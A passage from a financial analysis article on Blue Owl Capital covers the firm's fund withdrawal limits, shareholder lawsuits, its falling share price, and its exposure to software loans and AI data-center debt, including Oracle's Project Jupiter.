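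Investors had lost the right to ask for their money, although Blue Owl had said in November that it planned to resume redemptions. The board would now decide the size and timing of payments, so investors who needed all their money had to wait, and those who wanted to stay invested got 30% back anyway. Calling the fund "gated" describes investors' rights accurately but wrongly suggests that no money was coming out.

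Investors could also sell to an outsider at a loss. Boaz Weinstein's hedge fund, Saba Capital Management, and Cox Capital Partners offered to buy OBDC II shares at a discount that Bloomberg had earlier put at 20% to 35%. Holders of less than 1% of the shares accepted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl BDC Investors Rebuff Boaz Weinstein’s Buyout Offer* (2026). The rest may still have been unhappy with the fund but unwilling to sell at that price.

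### The lawsuits

Alexander Goldman, a shareholder, sued Blue Owl Capital, Lipschultz, Ostrover and Kirshenbaum in federal court in New York on December 3, 2025. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025) concerns losses on OWL shares, so investors in OBDC II would not benefit from the case just because the fund had closed its tenders.

The lawsuit alleges that executives misled shareholders between February and November 2025 by repeatedly saying there was "no meaningful pressure to our asset base from redemptions." According to InvestmentNews, the lawsuit cites $150 million of withdrawals from OBDC II in the first nine months of 2025, up 20% from a year earlier. Blue Owl's obvious reply is that $150 million was about 0.05% of the more than $300 billion it managed at the end of 2025. The shareholders' stronger argument is that the withdrawals were serious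 for OBDC II itself and an early warning about the other non-traded funds.

The second case, *Delman v. Blue Owl Credit Advisors*, challenges the fees OBDC pays its manager. O'Melveny's *Scrutiny in Private Credit Is Expanding, Creating New Litigation Risks* (2026), a law firm's survey of such cases, describes the argument that the manager has a reason to overvalue OBDC's loans, because it estimates their value and charges fees based partly on that estimate. According to the complaint, the fees rose 47% between 2021 and 2025, to $414.4 million, and OBDC's shares had traded at least 20% below NAV since November 2025.

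The conflict of interest is real, but neither number shows that the valuations were wrong. OBDC absorbed another Blue Owl fund in January 2025, which would have raised its fees even if the valuations were perfect. The February sale also supports the manager's valuations of the loans sold. The plaintiff has to show that the fees were far too large for the services provided, which O'Melveny considers hard to do. As of May 2026, neither case had reached the stage at which a judge decides whether to dismiss it.

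### Withdrawals from OCIC and OTIC

Blue Owl's two large non-traded BDCs kept their tenders open and bought back more than $1.5 billion of shares in the fourth quarter of 2025, as Nicholson reported in *Blue Owl BDCs Complete Share Repurchases Totaling More Than $1.5 Billion*. OTIC let investors redeem about 15% of its NAV, three times the usual limit.

Withdrawal requests then surged, and Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl BDCs Impose Caps After Facing 41%, 22% Requests to Exit* (2026) called the increase unprecedented among major firms. Both funds now enforced the 5% limit. OTIC had met requests in full a quarter earlier, but in the first quarter of 2026 it paid investors about 12 cents per dollar requested.

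| Quarter | OCIC requests | OTIC requests | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | 5.2% | 15.4% | More than $1.5 billion |
| First, 2026 | 21.9% | 40.7% | $5.4 billion |
| Second, 2026 | 18.8% | 38.1% | $4.7 billion |
| Third, 2026 | 16.8% | 39% | $4.2 billion |

An OCIC investor who asked to redeem all their shares in the first quarter, and all their remaining shares in each later tender, would have redeemed about 60% of the original shares after three tenders. In OTIC the figure is about a third, slightly more than OBDC II planned to return to all its investors in one payment.

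The 2026 totals count many of the same requests more than once. Blue Owl requires OCIC investors whose requests were only partly met to submit the rest again the next quarter. For example, suppose a fund has 10,000 shares, and the holders of 2,200 want to leave and nobody else ever does. In the first quarter, requests are 22%, and the fund buys 500 shares. In the second, the remaining 1,700 requests are 17.9% of the 9,500 shares left, and the fund buys 475. In the third, the remaining 1,225 are 13.6%. Requests over the three quarters total 5,125 shares, more than half the fund, although the holders of only 2,200 wanted to leave.

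Investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they request also have a reason to request more than they want. But investors have to fill in a new form to resubmit a request from the previous quarter, which shows that they still want to leave.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of new withdrawal requests. If investors had resubmitted every unmet request in the third quarter and nobody else had asked, OCIC's requests would have fallen from 18.8% of the shares to about 14.5%. They fell to 16.8%, so new requests came to perhaps 2% of the shares, or more if some investors did not resubmit. On the same assumption, OTIC's requests would have fallen to about 35%, but they rose to 39%. OTIC said the vast majority were resubmissions, which fits these figures, but new requests seem to have increased.

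Blue Owl blamed the redemption requests on "heightened negative sentiment" toward direct lending and software, not on the funds' performance, in a statement quoted by Alternative Credit Investor's *Blue Owl blames ‘negative sentiment’ for growing redemption requests* (2026). OCIC's net asset value was $9.11 a share at the end of March, unchanged from three months earlier, as Nicholson reported in *Blue Owl’s OCIC Absorbs $988M in Q1 Redemptions as NAV Holds*. The funds had stopped counting interest on loans that made up only 0.2% of each portfolio by value, because they doubted the borrowers would pay it. These figures support Blue Owl's explanation, although they depend partly on its own valuations.

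Apollo's fund received withdrawal requests for 16.8% of its shares in the second quarter, close to OCIC's 18.8%. A Goldman Sachs fund received requests for only 3.2%, so bad publicity about private credit did not affect every fund equally. *Blue Owl flagship fund withdrawal requests slow as private credit turmoil eases*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, attributes OTIC's requests, which were well above those at the largest funds, to its specialized portfolio and a small group of investors concentrated in Asia. Semafor's *Blue Owl faces withdrawal flood as private credit jitters persist* cites an unnamed executive as saying that some large institutions were among those leaving OCIC and OTIC.

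OCIC could have paid out more than its 5% limit. In the second quarter it had $11.6 billion in available funds against $3.6 billion in withdrawal requests, but much of the liquidity in such a fund is borrowing capacity. It owed $0.84, net of cash, for every dollar of NAV. Borrowing $3.6 billion to meet all the requests would have raised that to about $1.27, just above its target range of $0.90 to $1.25. The limit left the remaining shareholders in a fund with less debt.

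OCIC took in less money than it paid out. It received about $1.2 billion in new money and reinvested dividends in roughly the first five months of 2026, while its first two tenders of the year totaled more than $1.9 billion. Glenn Schorr of Evercore considers weak sales of new shares the longer-lasting problem for non-traded BDCs.

In October, one executive thought demand to leave such funds might be "cresting" but expected the backlog to take time to clear (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *Pace of investors selling nontraded BDCs slows but remains significant, says Fitch*). Blue Owl has disclosed each quarter's withdrawal requests in the first days of the next quarter, so the figures for the fourth quarter of 2026 should appear in early January.

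## What the share price and the credit warnings show

In late November 2025, Blue Owl's shares (OWL) traded at $13.79. They had lost nearly half their value since January, while the S&P 500 had gained 13%. *Blue Owl Has Had A Rough Year. Will Things Turn Up?* (Alpert, 2025) noted that investors had come to doubt both private credit and AI data centers, and that Blue Owl was a leader in both. By April 2026 the shares were below $10. *Blue Owl Capital Inc. $OWL Stock* (Kearing, 2026) gives a value for one investor's holding that implies a price of about $9.28 at the end of September, before most of the autumn sell-off in AI stocks.

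| Date | OWL | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | $13.79 | Tricolor and First Brands fail, Hyperion deal closes, fund merger collapses |
| Late February 2026 | Down about 60% in 13 months | Software stocks slump, OBDC II ends its tenders |
| April 2026 | Below $10 | OCIC and OTIC enforce their 5% limits |
| End of September 2026 | About $9.28 | Banks quote loans for an Oracle data center at a discount |

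Only part of the fall in Blue Owl's shares was specific to the company. Ares's shares also did badly in 2025, and Ares, Blackstone and Apollo all fell on the February day when OWL dropped as much as 10%. But Sholto Heaton writes in *An AI bust could hit private credit* that Blue Owl did noticeably worse than Apollo or Ares in 2025, and points out that private credit is a smaller part of those two firms' business.

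Blue Owl's profits were still growing, with earnings from fees up 19% in 2025, according to Blue Owl Capital's *4Q 2025 Earnings* (2026), so the fall in its share price reflected investors' doubts about future earnings. The firm set a dividend of $0.92 a share for 2026, more than the $0.84 a share of distributable earnings (roughly, the cash profit available for dividends) it made in 2025, so earnings would have to grow to cover it. At a share price of $9.28, the dividend yields almost 10%, and investors would have paid more for the shares if they had expected that growth.

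### Which explanation fits the timing

Tricolor, a lender to car buyers with poor credit, and First Brands, an auto-parts supplier, went bankrupt in September 2025. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, took the failures as a warning about credit in general. Lipschultz called the attempt to link the bankruptcies to private credit an "odd kind of fear-mongering" and suggested that banks check their own books for cockroaches, as Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl Chief Points to Bank Loans for Dimon Cockroach Warning* (2025) reports.

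The bank analyst Jeff Davis (2026) thinks listed BDCs began trading well below NAV because these failures made investors suspect there was a lot of bad lending. If so, the failures indirectly sank the OBDC II merger, which depended on OBDC's share price. They can't have caused the start of OWL's decline, which began in January 2025, eight months before them.

Fear about data-center debt matches the timing of OWL's fall less well. In October 2025 the Hyperion bonds jumped in price within days of their sale, in a year when OWL was falling. This isn't decisive, because Meta's guarantee protects those bonds better than it protects Blue Owl's funds. OWL's response to Google's spending plan is clearer evidence. On February 4, 2026, Google raised its planned capital spending from $93 billion to between $175 billion and $185 billion, which should have been good news for a firm that builds data centers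 for companies like Google. The next day OWL fell for the eleventh trading day in a row. Some investors may have seen Google's plan as another sign of excess, but of the first five analysts to speak on Blue Owl's February 5 call, two asked about software loans and one about redemptions.

The software explanation fits early 2026 well. Lipschultz said on the call that an index of software stocks had fallen 20% in a year, as investors worried that companies would use AI to build their own programs cheaply. The two big non-traded funds had the same manager and the same bad press, yet in the fourth quarter of 2025 investors asked to redeem about 15% of OTIC, the technology fund, and only about 5% of OCIC.

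OWL's market value dropped by $2.4 billion when Blue Owl ended OBDC II's tenders, according to Financial Planning, although the whole fund was worth $1.6 billion. Losing the fees from that one fund could not plausibly explain the drop. Shareholders must have concluded that Blue Owl would find it harder to sell all its funds to individuals, and would therefore lose more in fees than the size of the withdrawals suggested. Kirshenbaum had already admitted that the firm was behind the five-year growth targets it had given investors, citing software, slower sales of non-traded BDCs and rising tenders.

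The shares probably fell in 2026 because fear about software loans led investors to withdraw money, which lowered expectations for fees. It is less clear what started the slide in early 2025.

### Software loans and data centers are opposite bets

Blue Owl's software loans do badly if AI succeeds and customers abandon the borrowers' products, while its data centers do badly if demand for AI disappoints and tenants can't pay or won't renew. OWL's share price combines these opposing risks, so the size of a 60% fall doesn't show how much of it reflects expectations about AI demand.

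The two risks don't cancel out, because Blue Owl could lose on both. AI could ruin software companies and still earn too little to pay for all the data centers, or chips could become so efficient that the world needs fewer of them.

Quartz makes the same distinction and quotes figures from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Direct loans to companies that sell software by subscription grew from about $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion at the end of 2025, or 19% of all direct lending. Private credit to AI firms had passed $200 billion. On these numbers, private lenders have more than twice as much riding on software companies surviving AI as on AI companies themselves. (Much data-center debt is in bonds and bank loans, which aren't in the $200 billion.)

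Estimates of software exposure for BDCs alone vary with what counts as software. Octus, a credit research firm, found that software companies made up 29% of BDC portfolios, measured at cost, in September 2025. Jefferies estimated about 20%, partly because some funds classify their software borrowers under other industries.

Kirshenbaum put software loans at 8% of the assets Blue Owl manages, or about $25 billion. That share is misleadingly low for an investor in a loan fund, because the total includes real estate and stakes in other managers. Software loans are about a fifth of Blue Owl's direct lending, and software is 64% of OTIC. In 2023 Packer described the firm as "probably the largest lender" to software companies owned by private equity.

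### Losses so far, and forecasts

Very few of these loans have gone bad. Blue Owl's net losses on direct lending have averaged 0.08% a year. In February 2026, loans on non-accrual (those whose interest the lender has stopped counting as income) were 0.1% of the portfolio at OTF, its listed technology BDC. Blue Owl also reported no meaningful rise in requests to amend loans, which matters because a lender can keep a struggling borrower off the non-accrual list by easing the loan's terms.

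All of this describes the past, but the worry is about 2027 and 2028. Lipschultz answers that software loans average about 30% of the borrower's value, so the borrower would have to lose 70% of its value before lenders lost principal. But he measures that value at the time a private equity firm bought the company. Antoine Flamarion, a founder of the asset manager Tikehau Capital, told Bloomberg that many firms had paid 20 or even 40 times earnings for software companies, and contrasted this with nine times earnings.

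If a company is bought at 20 times earnings and a loan covers 30% of the price, the loan is six times earnings. If buyers will later pay only nine times earnings, the loan is 67% of the company's value, a level that is uncomfortable for the lender but still leaves the loan covered. Had the original price been 40 times earnings, the loan would be 12 times earnings, more than the company is now worth, even if its earnings had not fallen. Lipschultz says that earnings at Blue Owl's software borrowers have risen about 50% since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Growth of that size would reduce the second loan to eight times earnings, slightly less than the company's value.

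Bruce Richards of Marathon Asset Management, another credit investor, expects 15% of direct loans to software companies to default in 2027 and 2028, when many of those loans fall due. He calls this a mathematical certainty, but it is a forecast. Lenders' losses would also depend on how much they recover. Tony Yoseloff of Davidson Kempner said that recoveries on first-lien loans (those with the first claim on a borrower's assets) had averaged under 40 cents on the dollar for five years. Lipschultz claims that Blue Owl's recoveries are 80 cents on the dollar.

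If 15% of software loans defaulted, lenders would lose 9% of their software loans at Yoseloff's rate and 3% at Lipschultz's. For a fund like OTIC, with 64% in software, that is 5.8% or 1.9% of the portfolio. If the fund had also borrowed a dollar for each dollar of NAV, its investors would lose about 11.5% or 3.8%. OTIC returned 8.4% in 2025, so the largest of these losses would equal less than a year and a half of returns, which would be bad for people who bought the fund for steady income but not a collapse.

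### Whether Blue Owl is a warning sign

Comparisons with 2008 became common in February 2026, after OBDC II ended its tender offers. Mohamed El-Erian, a former head of Pimco, asked whether this was a "canary-in-the-coalmine moment." Orlando Gemes of Fourier Asset Management saw "strikingly familiar" red flags in weaker protections for lenders and in complicated withdrawal terms that hide from investors how hard it is to get out. Boaz Weinstein said the market was "breaking down" even in good times, though he was trying to buy Blue Owl's funds at a discount and stood to gain if their investors agreed with him.

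Ed Zitron and Logan Burke, the critics quoted by Commercial Observer, are more concerned with risky data-center deals. Their criticism doesn't depend on withdrawals from BDCs, which do little to support it.

Lipschultz's best argument against the alarm is that shareholders lose their money before senior lenders do. He told Alpert it is therefore "mathematically incompatible" to fear for the lenders and still be excited about all the investments that get paid after them. If thousands of borrowers were about to default, the stock and bond markets would have to be wrecked too. This is a good reply to anyone predicting a general credit crisis from OWL's price, but a weaker one about software, where stock prices did fall. It also doesn't reassure OWL's shareholders, who can lose a great deal if fees grow more slowly, even if every loan is repaid.

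Bank of America's analysts thought the February sell-off had made Blue Owl, Ares and Apollo good buys. A UBS analyst said the $1.4 billion loan sale helped "validate" Blue Owl's loan book. Shlomo Chopp thinks critics have been unfair to the firm.

Davis is between the two camps. He thinks Blue Owl's investors bought something illiquid and then regretted it, so he doesn't consider the company an early warning in itself. But the episode reminded him of 2007, when a bank's finance chief told him that assets valued by a model would eventually have to be valued by the market. He thinks a series of failures elsewhere could still frighten investors into pulling out.

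Blue Owl also attracts so much attention because BDCs must publish the names of their borrowers and the value of each loan, and most private credit funds don't. Its BDCs are therefore one of the few places where outsiders can look for signs of trouble, which makes them a poor sample of the rest of private credit.

### What the 6% figure leaves out

Blue Owl says digital infrastructure is only about 6% of the assets it manages, which is about $19 billion of roughly $315 billion. That share is a reasonable measure of how much the firm's current fees depend on data centers, although its real estate funds also own some.

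The 6% figure, or $19 billion, is a poor measure of how much data-center debt Blue Owl has helped to create. The Hyperion bonds alone come to $27.3 billion, so the figure must leave out most of the projects' borrowing, which others hold. Blue Owl raised $64 billion of that debt in 2025, more than three times the $19 billion.

Blue Owl had close to 14 gigawatts of leased and owned data-center capacity in October 2026 and another 21 gigawatts in its pipeline, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). At Hyperion's cost of about $13.5 billion per gigawatt, 14 gigawatts would cost nearly $190 billion to build. The true cost is probably lower, since many of the firm's data centers are older and simpler. Even at half that price, the buildings would have cost several times the amount implied by the 6%.

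### The warnings from Moody's, S&P and the BIS

Moody's, the rating agency, published research on October 27, 2026 about private credit's growing exposure to AI. It was concerned about business ties among the companies involved and the large volume of loans, in AI and other industries, due between 2027 and 2029. It also warned that delays in construction, power or tenant preparations can postpone a data center's income just when the owner needs to refinance. A finished building may have no electricity or no paying users, so Moody's wants analysts to check whether it is earning money.

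Loans made between 2020 and 2022 are now coming due, and part of the problem in refinancing them is that interest rates in many regions are far higher than in 2021, as Wang Jing (2026) reports for the Chinese business magazine Caixin. This matters less for the typical BDC borrower, whose interest rate floats and has already gone up. A bigger problem for that borrower is that a new lender may not advance as much against a company that is now worth less.

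S&P had issued a narrower warning four days earlier. It tracked 146 American data-center projects that had been delayed or canceled, about three quarters of them because of local opposition, according to Dong Jing (2026) on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. A long delay can force the owner to cut the rent or allow the tenant to cancel the lease. S&P said the effect on credit ratings had been limited so far.

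According to the BIS, private loans to AI firms average $169 million, against $90 million for other borrowers, and could total $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Yet their interest margins and maturities are similar to those on other private loans. Bond investors, by contrast, charged CoreWeave's landlord far more than Meta's. Either private lenders have picked unusually safe AI borrowers, or they aren't charging extra for the risk of a bust.

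### How a tenant's default would reach everyone else

Project Jupiter, a New Mexico data center that Oracle is renting to supply OpenAI, ran into the kind of delay Moody's described. Banks lent $18 billion for it in late 2025. On September 18, 2026, some of them, including Santander and Jefferies, were privately quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to TMTPost's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. At those prices, the paper loss on the whole loan would be $1.6 billion to $2 billion.

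Within a week, Oracle had sent a Blue Owl subsidiary a force majeure notice over power delays, claiming that events beyond its control might prevent it from meeting its obligations on time. Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) quotes a source who said that Oracle is responsible for securing the power, cannot end the lease under any circumstances and must cover the cost of the debt. Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its roughly $3 billion of equity in the project during development and expects about 11% afterward. If those terms are right, a year's delay costs Blue Owl's investors about $60 million, or 2% of their investment. Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

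A default by Oracle would be far more serious. The project is financed with $3 billion of equity and $18 billion of debt, so a fall of one seventh in its value would wipe out the owners' stake. If the only replacement tenant would pay 30% less and the value fell in proportion, from $21 billion to $14.7 billion, the banks would get back about 82 cents on the dollar. The September quotes were well above that. A buyer who pays 90 cents on the dollar for a loan with four years to run earns nearly three extra percentage points a year, so that price can mean lenders want a higher return for the risk, even if they don't expect a default.

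After the owners, banks would take the loss at Jupiter, while bondholders led by Pimco, which invests on behalf of others, would take it at Hyperion and in Michigan. Insurers and pension funds are natural buyers of such long, investment-grade debt. Pension funds also supply equity to data-center funds, so one could lose on both its debt and its equity if a single tenant defaulted. Individuals would lose through ODIT. A BDC investor would be affected mainly if the default frightened lenders in general, because banks also lend to BDCs and a borrower with a loan due in 2028 needs a lender willing to refinance it.

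Insurers and pension funds seldom have to sell quickly, so such a crisis would unfold more slowly than the one in 2008. Sholto Heaton accepts that private credit could soften the damage by keeping bad loans away from banks. But he remembers that investors said the same of mortgage securities before 2008, and he doubts that anyone can tell who would bear the losses. Jupiter's lenders were banks, which supports his doubt.

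The asset managers reply that their tenants have signed long leases and can afford them. Lipschultz says Blue Owl's leases generally run 15 to 20 years with annual rent increases. Ares signs investment-grade hyperscalers for 12 to 15 years with no right to terminate, and Blackstone says 96% of its data-center counterparties are investment grade, with an average market value of $2.5 trillion. Tenants like those are very unlikely to default. Hyperion's leases run only four years, but Meta's guarantee makes up for most of the shorter term.

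That argument is less reassuring for Blue Owl's riskier tenants, Oracle and CoreWeave. Lipschultz acknowledged its limit when he said of Blue Owl's tenants, "Unless they are bankrupt, they owe the money."
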